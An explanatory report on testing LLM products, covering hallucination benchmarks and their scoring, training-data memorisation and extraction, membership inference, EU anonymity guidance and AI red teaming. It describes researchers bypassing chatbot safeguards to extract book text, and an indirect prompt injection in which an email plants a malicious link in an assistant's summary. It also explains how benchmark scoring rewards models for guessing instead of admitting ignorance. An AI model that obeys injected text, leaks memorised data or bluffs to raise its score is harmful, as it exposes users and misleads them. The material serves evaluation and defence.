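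For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents repeat it. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new.

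Other errors arise because the training text contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat, or because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" each time. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the user's text, as the wrong count of Ds does, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training text or the outside world, as a wrong birthday does.

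A finished product need not hallucinate. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never do so. Developers use later stages of training to teach models to admit ignorance sometimes, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

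One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the test question itself. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point when *t* is 50% and nine points when *t* is 90%, so at 90% guessing usually lowers the score.

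The argument about scoring is less well supported than the mathematical argument about the first training stage. It depends on the assumption that developers train their models to do well on popular tests, and Kalai and colleagues did not show experimentally that changing the scoring reduces hallucinations.

### What an accuracy score can hide

OpenAI's results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with one agreed answer each, show how much the scoring rule matters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the models answer without browsing the web, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The last two rows are calculated from them.

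| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Correct minus wrong, in points | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also makes many more errors. In 1,000 questions, it would give 20 more correct answers and 490 more wrong ones. About three-quarters of its answers would be wrong.

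The comparison fits the argument about guessing, since o4-mini almost never declined to answer and gained a little accuracy as a result. It cannot prove the argument, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

Subtracting the wrong answers also has a drawback. Both models score below zero, so a useless program that refused every question would outscore them. Anyone comparing models needs to see all three shares.

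### Tests of factual recall

Newer tests of recall use harder questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model under test receives no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another language model grades the answers, and its mistakes also affect the scores.

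The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, calculated as 100 × (correct − wrong) / (all questions). Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured up to then. The firm revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

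| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31%* | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2025 | 65.4% | 22%* | 63.6% | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 67.2% | 24%* | 72.6% | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | October 2026 | 79% | 12%* | 57%* | 67 |

Models have improved a great deal in a year. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best result at launch, though it answered almost a third of the questions incorrectly. Fable 5.2 answers about an eighth of a harder set incorrectly.

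The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% therefore applies only to the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, not to all its answers. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Fable 5 even though it answered more questions correctly, because it also attempted more questions it could not answer. The two effects cancelled out in the net score.

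Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, ranks third at 8%, so a low rate does not prove that a model knows a lot. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, and Fable 5.2 leads. If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, as it would with a 90% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher, at around −9, even if it answered only a fifth of the questions correctly, because it would be wrong on about 3% of all questions. A model might also answer more cautiously if its instructions stated the larger penalty. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in real use, but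 they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm differs between applications.

Recall tests leave out the documents and search tools that many products, including the retailer's assistant, rely on.

### Tests against documents and of long answers

A faithfulness test gives a model documents and checks whether its output keeps to them. In Vectara's test, models summarise a collection of texts and a separate classifier judges whether each text supports its summary. Models can rank differently on faithfulness than on recall. According to CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best AA-Omniscience score among the models it compared in spring 2026, but its hallucination rate on Vectara's test was 12.0%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, and newer models have since replaced these,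 but the two tests do measure different abilities. Remembering an obscure fact does not help a model summarise a text, and may even lead it to add something the text does not contain.

Testing for faithfulness fits the retailer's problem more closely, because its assistant answers from company documents. But the test doesn't check whether the model received the right document. If the search program retrieves last year's returns policy, the assistant can report it faithfully and still mislead the customer. The test can also miss omissions, because an answer that leaves out the exception for sale items may not contradict the policy.

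Long answers need a different method because a single answer can contain both correct and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer into short statements of one fact each, then calculates the share that a chosen reference supports. In a test on biographies written by ChatGPT, Wikipedia supported 58% of the statements.

This method finds errors that a single verdict on a whole document would obscure, but a high average score can still hide a document with errors. If each statement had a 99% chance of being true, independently of the rest, a report with 50 statements would have only about a 60% chance of being free of errors. The share of supported statements also gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine. The result depends on the reference too, since a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported.

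Some tests use a stricter rule. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which agents carry out 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check the finished work against the documents supplied with each task. One material hallucination reduces the credit to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. This is closer to how a client would treat a contract with an invented clause, but the score doesn't distinguish between one such clause and ten.

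### From a published score to a particular product

The retailer cannot infer its own error rate from any of these scores. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and used leading models to check that they were difficult. Customers' questions about refunds should be easier. But the retailer's documents may contradict each other, and its customers may ask questions based on a mistake, such as how to use a 60-day return period that does not exist. The wording of the retailer's instructions and the quality of its search program also affect the error rate. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models may not hold in other settings or for questions of different difficulty.

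Researchers in law and medicine have assessed hallucination risk by testing products on the work their users do. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research services that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. They wrote more than 200 questions that a lawyer might ask, including some based on a false premise, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the claim. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tests took place in 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how the same services perform today. Retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, and a test that only checked whether the cited cases existed would have missed many of them.

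*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) tested models that wrote clinical notes from records of consultations, under 18 configurations. Clinicians compared 12,999 sentences with their sources and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They also judged how serious each error was, and rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

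The rate of 1.47% is not directly comparable to the legal results because it was measured per sentence, while the legal study measured errors per answer. Even if errors are rare in individual sentences, a note of 20 or 30 sentences is more likely to contain one. The severity ratings are at least as useful as the rate, since neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience distinguishes harmless errors from dangerous ones.

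Both evaluations needed experts to write questions or read answers, which is expensive. For the retailer, the experts would be staff who know the returns policy well enough to tell whether an answer about it is correct. Their results would apply only to the version of the assistant they tested, with the documents it had at the time.

### Whether people catch the errors

Many organisations rely on a person to check AI output before anyone acts on it. This works only if the person notices the errors, but an LLM usually states false claims in the same confident tone as true ones, and its invented references have an author, a title and a date, as real ones do.

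In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm corrected a report on automated welfare penalties that it had written for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report had already passed through the firm and the department when Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not confirm that the model had caused the errors. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

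*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how AI affects people's judgement when it is wrong. In an experiment, management consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. This is indirect evidence, because the consultants were solving a problem with the model's help rather than reviewing a finished draft, and it concerns a model from 2023. Still, some of the consultants evidently accepted the model's wrong answer, even though they were skilled and had all the information they needed to reject it.

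The largest collection of hallucination cases comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about filings that contain hallucinated material, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database had about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

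The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

Part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept finding older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters may rise too. The database also includes only false citations that a court has noticed and written about.

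Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They often had no professional to check their work, so the total is not a count of failed reviews. Other entries record failures by people whose job included checking. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. For *Payne v. State*, decided in May, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as responsible for false or misrepresented citations. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. Three entries from late April list specialist legal products as the tool involved, so a lawyer can't assume that a professional service has done the checking.

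The database cannot show how often reviewers succeed, because a false citation that a lawyer deletes before filing does not appear in a judgment. It does suggest that a reviewer can catch fake cases without special skill, since anyone with access to court records can check whether a case exists. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for this. Hicks's list of AI's legal mistakes ranges from fake cases to arguments that subtly damage the client's position. Such an argument may cite only real cases and quote them correctly, so to spot the problem a reviewer has to know the law well enough to have written the argument without AI.

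## How does data leak through outputs, and how is leakage tested?

An accurate answer can still do harm if it reaches the wrong person, and accuracy tests don't check who receives it. For example, if the retailer's assistant tells one customer about another's illness, a reviewer who compares the answer with the company's files will find no error.

Data can reach the wrong person through the assistant by at least five routes. A data-flow diagram or a review of access rights would reveal part of each.

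| Route | Example | What a diagram or access review shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | The model recites a stranger's phone number from a web page in its training text | That the supplier trained the model on web text | Which passages the model can reproduce |
| Retrieval for the wrong person | An answer to one customer draws on another's complaint letter | Who may open each file, and which account the search program uses | Whether the search program respects the asker's rights every time |
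| Other material in the context | The assistant repeats its confidential instructions, or part of another customer's chat | Which sources feed the context | What the model will repeat, and coding errors that mix up users |
| Inference | The assistant works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant | The purchase records | The conclusion, which no file contains |
| Action by an agent | The assistant forwards a whole letter to a courier who needs only the address | The email tool and its permitted recipients | What the model puts in each message |

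Leaks caused by retrieving files for the wrong person are easy to overlook. Every file in the retailer's data store may have a correct list of permitted readers, but the search program may run under a single account that can open all of them. Unless the program checks the rights of the customer who is asking, those lists have no effect on the answer. A leak can also combine several routes, as EchoLeak did with retrieval and an outgoing connection.

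*Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) separates the risks of a model from those of the system around it. Memorisation is a risk of the model, while retrieval, memory features, agents and the reuse of data from one application in another create risks in the system. The retailer can do little about what its supplier's model has memorised, but it decides what the search program retrieves and whom the assistant can email. Barberá and Popa-Fabre wrote the report for the Council of Europe committee responsible for Convention 108, an international data protection treaty. They also interviewed developers, auditors, regulators and companies that use LLMs, and found fragmented processes and few formal privacy assessments.

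Staff who paste secrets into a chatbot leak data through inputs rather than outputs, as Samsung engineers did with source code in 2023. The secret leaves the company before the model writes anything, so testing the model's answers would not prevent the leak. Companies need rules for staff, contracts with suppliers or software that blocks uploads. If the supplier trains a later model on what users typed, that model may repeat the secret in its outputs.

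### Planting a secret in the training text

One way to measure memorisation is to plant something in the training text and look for it afterwards. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, added invented secrets, such as a sentence containing a random number, before they trained a model. They then ranked the planted number against every other number of the same format, according to how probable each was under the trained model. Their measure is

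exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number ranks first among them, its exposure is about 30. If training did not affect its rank, the rank is random, and its exposure will be below 1 half the time.

The result is easy to interpret because the tester knows the secret appears nowhere else. But only someone who controls the training can use this method. The retailer could use it if it trained a model further on old customer letters, but not to test a model it rents.

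### Completing a known text

Outsiders can test for leakage only by looking for text that was already in the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They checked 1,800 outputs they suspected were memorised and confirmed 604. Some contained the names, phone numbers or email addresses of people who were not in the news, as Barberá and Popa-Fabre recount.

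In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that a commercial chatbot could leak in the same way. They spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, including a real person's email signature with contact details. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched a large collection of text that the company had probably used.

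Models are much more likely to memorise a sequence that is repeated in their training data. Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite a 2022 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models generate a sequence about 1,000 times as often when it occurs ten times in the training data as when it occurs once. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

The standard measurement is a completion test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A single attempt gives only a yes or no, and the next may turn out differently, so researchers now estimate the probability of reproduction by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. This product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, it would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time.

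*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability throughout 200 books for 14 models with downloadable weights. Books suit this test because researchers can obtain the full text and know that some developers trained on it. For each of two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

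| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
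| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained them. An assessor who saw only that average would not have known about the two books. Averages could mislead in the same way about personal data, because a model might reproduce almost nothing about most people but a good deal about someone whose details recur across many web pages.

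#### How a test can miss memorised text

Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original by a word or a comma, though a slightly altered medical letter would disclose just as much. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed small differences in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. For the model OLMo 2 32B, the share of Wikipedia sequences that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some sequences in their experiments, the probability of reproduction rose from zero to more than 85%.

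Testers can also miss a leak by making too few attempts. Researchers who have the model's weights can calculate the probability of an exact passage directly, but a company that rents a model often has to repeat the prompt and count how often the passage appears. If a passage appears on 1% of attempts, twenty attempts would miss it about 82% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cooper and colleagues say that reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 attempts per passage. Their method follows only the most probable continuations and gives a guaranteed minimum for the passage's probability, using about as much computation as 20 attempts.

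The completion test usually misses passages that chatbots have memorised, because chatbots are trained to reply to a text instead of continuing it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how further training on new data can undo this effect and lead chatbots to output memorised text, including pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

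Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. In their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They had to bypass safeguards to extract text from the Claude and GPT models, but not from the other two.

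These cases favoured extraction because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books they already knew another model had memorised. Even so, most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the four products. All four models are now old. The experiments do show that a commercial product with safeguards could release very long stretches of training text.

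#### How a test can raise a false alarm

A model may also produce a training passage because the passage is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by also running the extraction test on similar text that the model cannot have memorised, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false alarms.

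They turn the comparison into a statistical test. The tester scores *N* comparison texts and the suspected one, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 999 comparison texts scores as high as the suspected one, *p* is 0.001. A tester who claims memorisation only at that level will, on average, wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 texts that were not in the training data. This guarantee depends on how closely the comparison texts resemble the suspected one.

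For 50-token passages from books, the probability of generating a passage that counted as evidence of memorisation was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for Llama 3.1 70B. At probabilities that low, nobody could run enough attempts to see the passage appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore want researchers to call text extractable only if they can show that the model memorised it and that it will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. For someone who wants to know whether a product will disclose a phone number, how many attempts it would take matters more than whether the model contains some trace of it.

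Estimates of memorisation vary widely, partly because methods differ. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

### Membership inference

Sometimes the fact that a record was in the training data is itself sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on the files of patients with a certain illness, anyone who could show that a person's file was among them would learn that person's diagnosis. Membership inference tests whether a record's presence in the training data can be detected. It usually works because models tend to give text from their training data a higher probability than other text, even when they can't recite it.

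It is hard to know how high a probability the model would have given the text without training on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with public training data and found that they barely outperformed guessing in most settings. Some earlier successes came from tests that compared older training text with newer text from outside the training data, so a method could succeed by detecting differences in dates and topics rather than membership.

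Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To rely on a positive result, people need to know how often the method would give one for a model that was not trained on the record. Measuring this would require a second model trained in the same way without the record, which outsiders almost never have. Zhang and colleagues do accept proof based on randomly generated strings that someone planted in advance, or on the reproduction of long passages.

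Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models and could detect whether a text was in the training data, but with limited success in realistic conditions. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, their method would correctly identify the training text less than 70% of the time.

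The dispute also affects negative results. If a method can hardly tell training text from other text, its failure to find a person's record is weak evidence that the record wasn't in the training data. The completion test has a similar limit. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out that a model may not have memorised a text it was trained on, or may have memorised it in a form that the test doesn't bring out.

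### Leaks from documents, memory and agents

To test whether retrieval leaks data, testers use a document store whose contents they know. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad: Exploring Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, built stores from medical conversations and company emails and tried to get the assistant to repeat them. In one configuration with GPT-3.5, nearly half of 250 prompts made the model copy retrieved text exactly. They also found that retrieval made the model less likely to reproduce its own training data. Adding RAG may therefore reduce leaks of training data while exposing the documents in the store.

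In these tests the search program would retrieve any document for anyone, so only the model's own behaviour could have prevented the leak. The result is a good reason to check permissions before the search program adds a passage to the context. Ordinary access testing can confirm that the check works. A tester logs in as one invented customer, asks about another, and looks for details found only in the second customer's file.

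Permission checks don't prevent every leak, because an assistant often needs information for one purpose that it should not use for another. The retailer's assistant may properly read about a customer's rash to approve a refund, but it should not mention the rash in a message to the courier. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information.

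Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to LLMs in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*. They wrote scenarios in which one person confides in another, then gave the models a task such as summarising a meeting or advising a third person. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%, in situations where people would not have done so.

In *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an agent with access to emails, notes or calendars had to write a message on the user's behalf, and the testers checked whether the message included a detail that didn't belong there. GPT-4 leaked such details in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models did much better when the testers asked them whether sharing the detail would be acceptable, so a questionnaire about privacy would have overestimated how well the agents behaved.

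Many assistants now also keep a memory of earlier conversations. *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, then set tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The figure reached 25.1% when the testers ran each prompt five times. Running each prompt only once would have missed most of these leaks, because the model disclosed different details each time.

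The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may leak less. The scores also depend on someone's judgement of what is appropriate, which can differ between cultures and workplaces. Barberá and Popa-Fabre warn that automated benchmarks typically test isolated tasks under controlled conditions and miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

Inference requires a different kind of test because there is no original text to match. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. The comments did not have to state the answer, so a filter that searched for addresses or salaries would have found nothing to remove.

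A false inference can also harm someone. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a chatbot that accused a German journalist of crimes he had only reported on. The model had learned to associate his name with the crimes because it often appeared near descriptions of them.

### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to a model that contains no personal data, although it still applies to any customer data that a company feeds into the model. Developers therefore have a strong interest in showing that their models are anonymous. The main official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote at the request of Ireland's regulator.

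The board rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Personal information can remain in the model's numbers even though it no longer looks like a record. Regulators should decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only with some probability;
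- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, they must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, given the cost, time and available technology. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Some models can't qualify as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

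The board calls for an "insignificant" likelihood and gives no percentage. The requirement covers every person in the training data, so an average rate of memorisation cannot satisfy it. A developer whose model reproduces 0.6% of passages could still fail because of the few people whose data is in those passages.

As evidence, regulators should look at how the developer chose its sources, removed personal data and trained the model. They should check whether the developer used differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. They should examine the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the developer's tests. The board's examples include tests for membership inference, repetition of training text, and reconstruction of training data from the model. The documents should record who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

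Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. This matters especially for membership inference, because many methods work poorly on LLMs and a developer could pass easily by choosing a weak one. If the documents don't convince the regulator that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance.

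The retailer can't leave all of this to its supplier. When a company deploys someone else's model and the model still contains personal data, regulators should ask whether the company checked that the developer trained it lawfully. The check can include where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. It should be more detailed for riskier uses.

The opinion relied on criteria for anonymity from 2014, which the board is now replacing. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria for a dataset: nobody should be able to single out a person's record as unique, link it to other data about the same person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. The draft also confirms that the same data can be anonymous for one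 organisation and personal for another that has the means to identify people.

One suggested way to check the inference criterion is to produce the data twice, once with a person's records and once without, and see whether the inference works only in the first case. For an LLM, this would require retraining the model, the same obstacle that Zhang and colleagues identify for membership inference.

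The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The definition of personal data is also in dispute. In February the EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject a European Commission proposal that they said would significantly narrow that definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

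### Are permission errors the bigger danger?

For a company like the retailer, so much work on memorisation may seem misplaced. A model that reproduces a stranger's email signature once in thousands of attempts looks harmless compared with a search program that shows every customer's letters to anyone who asks.

In two public incidents, AI services exposed data from ordinary storage or software through faults that a conventional security test could have found. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a software library had let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, later found that people could retrieve other users' prompts and answers from Meta's AI service because its servers did not check who was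 requesting them. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025 and told TechCrunch that it had found no sign of abuse.

The best-known disclosures of memorised personal data come from researchers who were looking for them, and researchers also discovered EchoLeak. There is little evidence that a chatbot has seriously harmed anyone by reciting their details from its training data.

That evidence has a gap, though, because companies may discover and report a smaller share of leaks of memorised text than of permission errors. When a server gives a file to the wrong user, its logs may show what happened. But a memorised phone number in an answer looks like any other phone number, and neither the reader nor the person it belongs to may realise where it came from.

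Memorisation is also harder to repair than the faults OpenAI and Meta could correct in their code. According to Barberá and Popa-Fabre, filters that block memorised text are easy to circumvent, and further training to make a model forget something does not fully prevent leaks and often makes the model worse at other tasks. Developers can remove duplicates from the data before training, but this also has limits and can create new ways for data to leak.

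Rare recall may also matter legally. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they wrote, that memorising a work in a model can infringe copyright, as can reproducing it in an answer. The EDPB's rule on anonymity also covers data that remains inside a model.

The retailer would still be right to test its search permissions and its assistant's emails first. Because it rents its model, it can ask the supplier for memorisation test results. If it later trained a model on its customers' letters, memorisation would become much more urgent, because restricting access to a letter would not remove its contents from the model.

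## What do AI red teams do, and what do they find?

In AI red teaming, people or tools act as attackers or ordinary users and look for any harmful failure, including kinds that nobody has thought to measure. The tests described so far are narrower, because each measures how often an expected failure occurs, such as a planted instruction that works, a false statement or a leaked address. A red team that spent a week with the retailer's assistant might find that it gives confident medical advice to customers who mention a rash. The tests for injection, hallucination and leakage would have missed this because none included a question about treatment.

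### From war games to chatbots

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a system, while a security red team starts from a particular adversary and works out what that adversary could do.

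When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, a US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. The order defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, such as discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but AI companies still use the term in this broad sense.

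An AI red team may play an intruder, as a security red team does, but it may also play a customer who words a question badly or a user in distress, because a generative AI system can do harm when nobody is attacking it. It also counts a hateful answer as a finding, even if no security control failed.

### Microsoft's scheme

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which the company formed in 2018. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks the products down into 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. So about three-quarters of the products were systems built around a model, like the retailer's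 assistant.

The team describes each finding in five parts. The last column of the table gives the five parts for an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, an assistant that summarises a user's email.

| Part | What it describes | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The assistant, including its access to the mailbox |
| Actor | The person the team imitates, who may be hostile or harmless | A scammer |
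| Techniques | The methods that lead to the failure | Indirect prompt injection through an email |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model does not reliably separate instructions from the text of an email |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The summary includes a malicious link, and a user who clicks on it may lose data or install malware |

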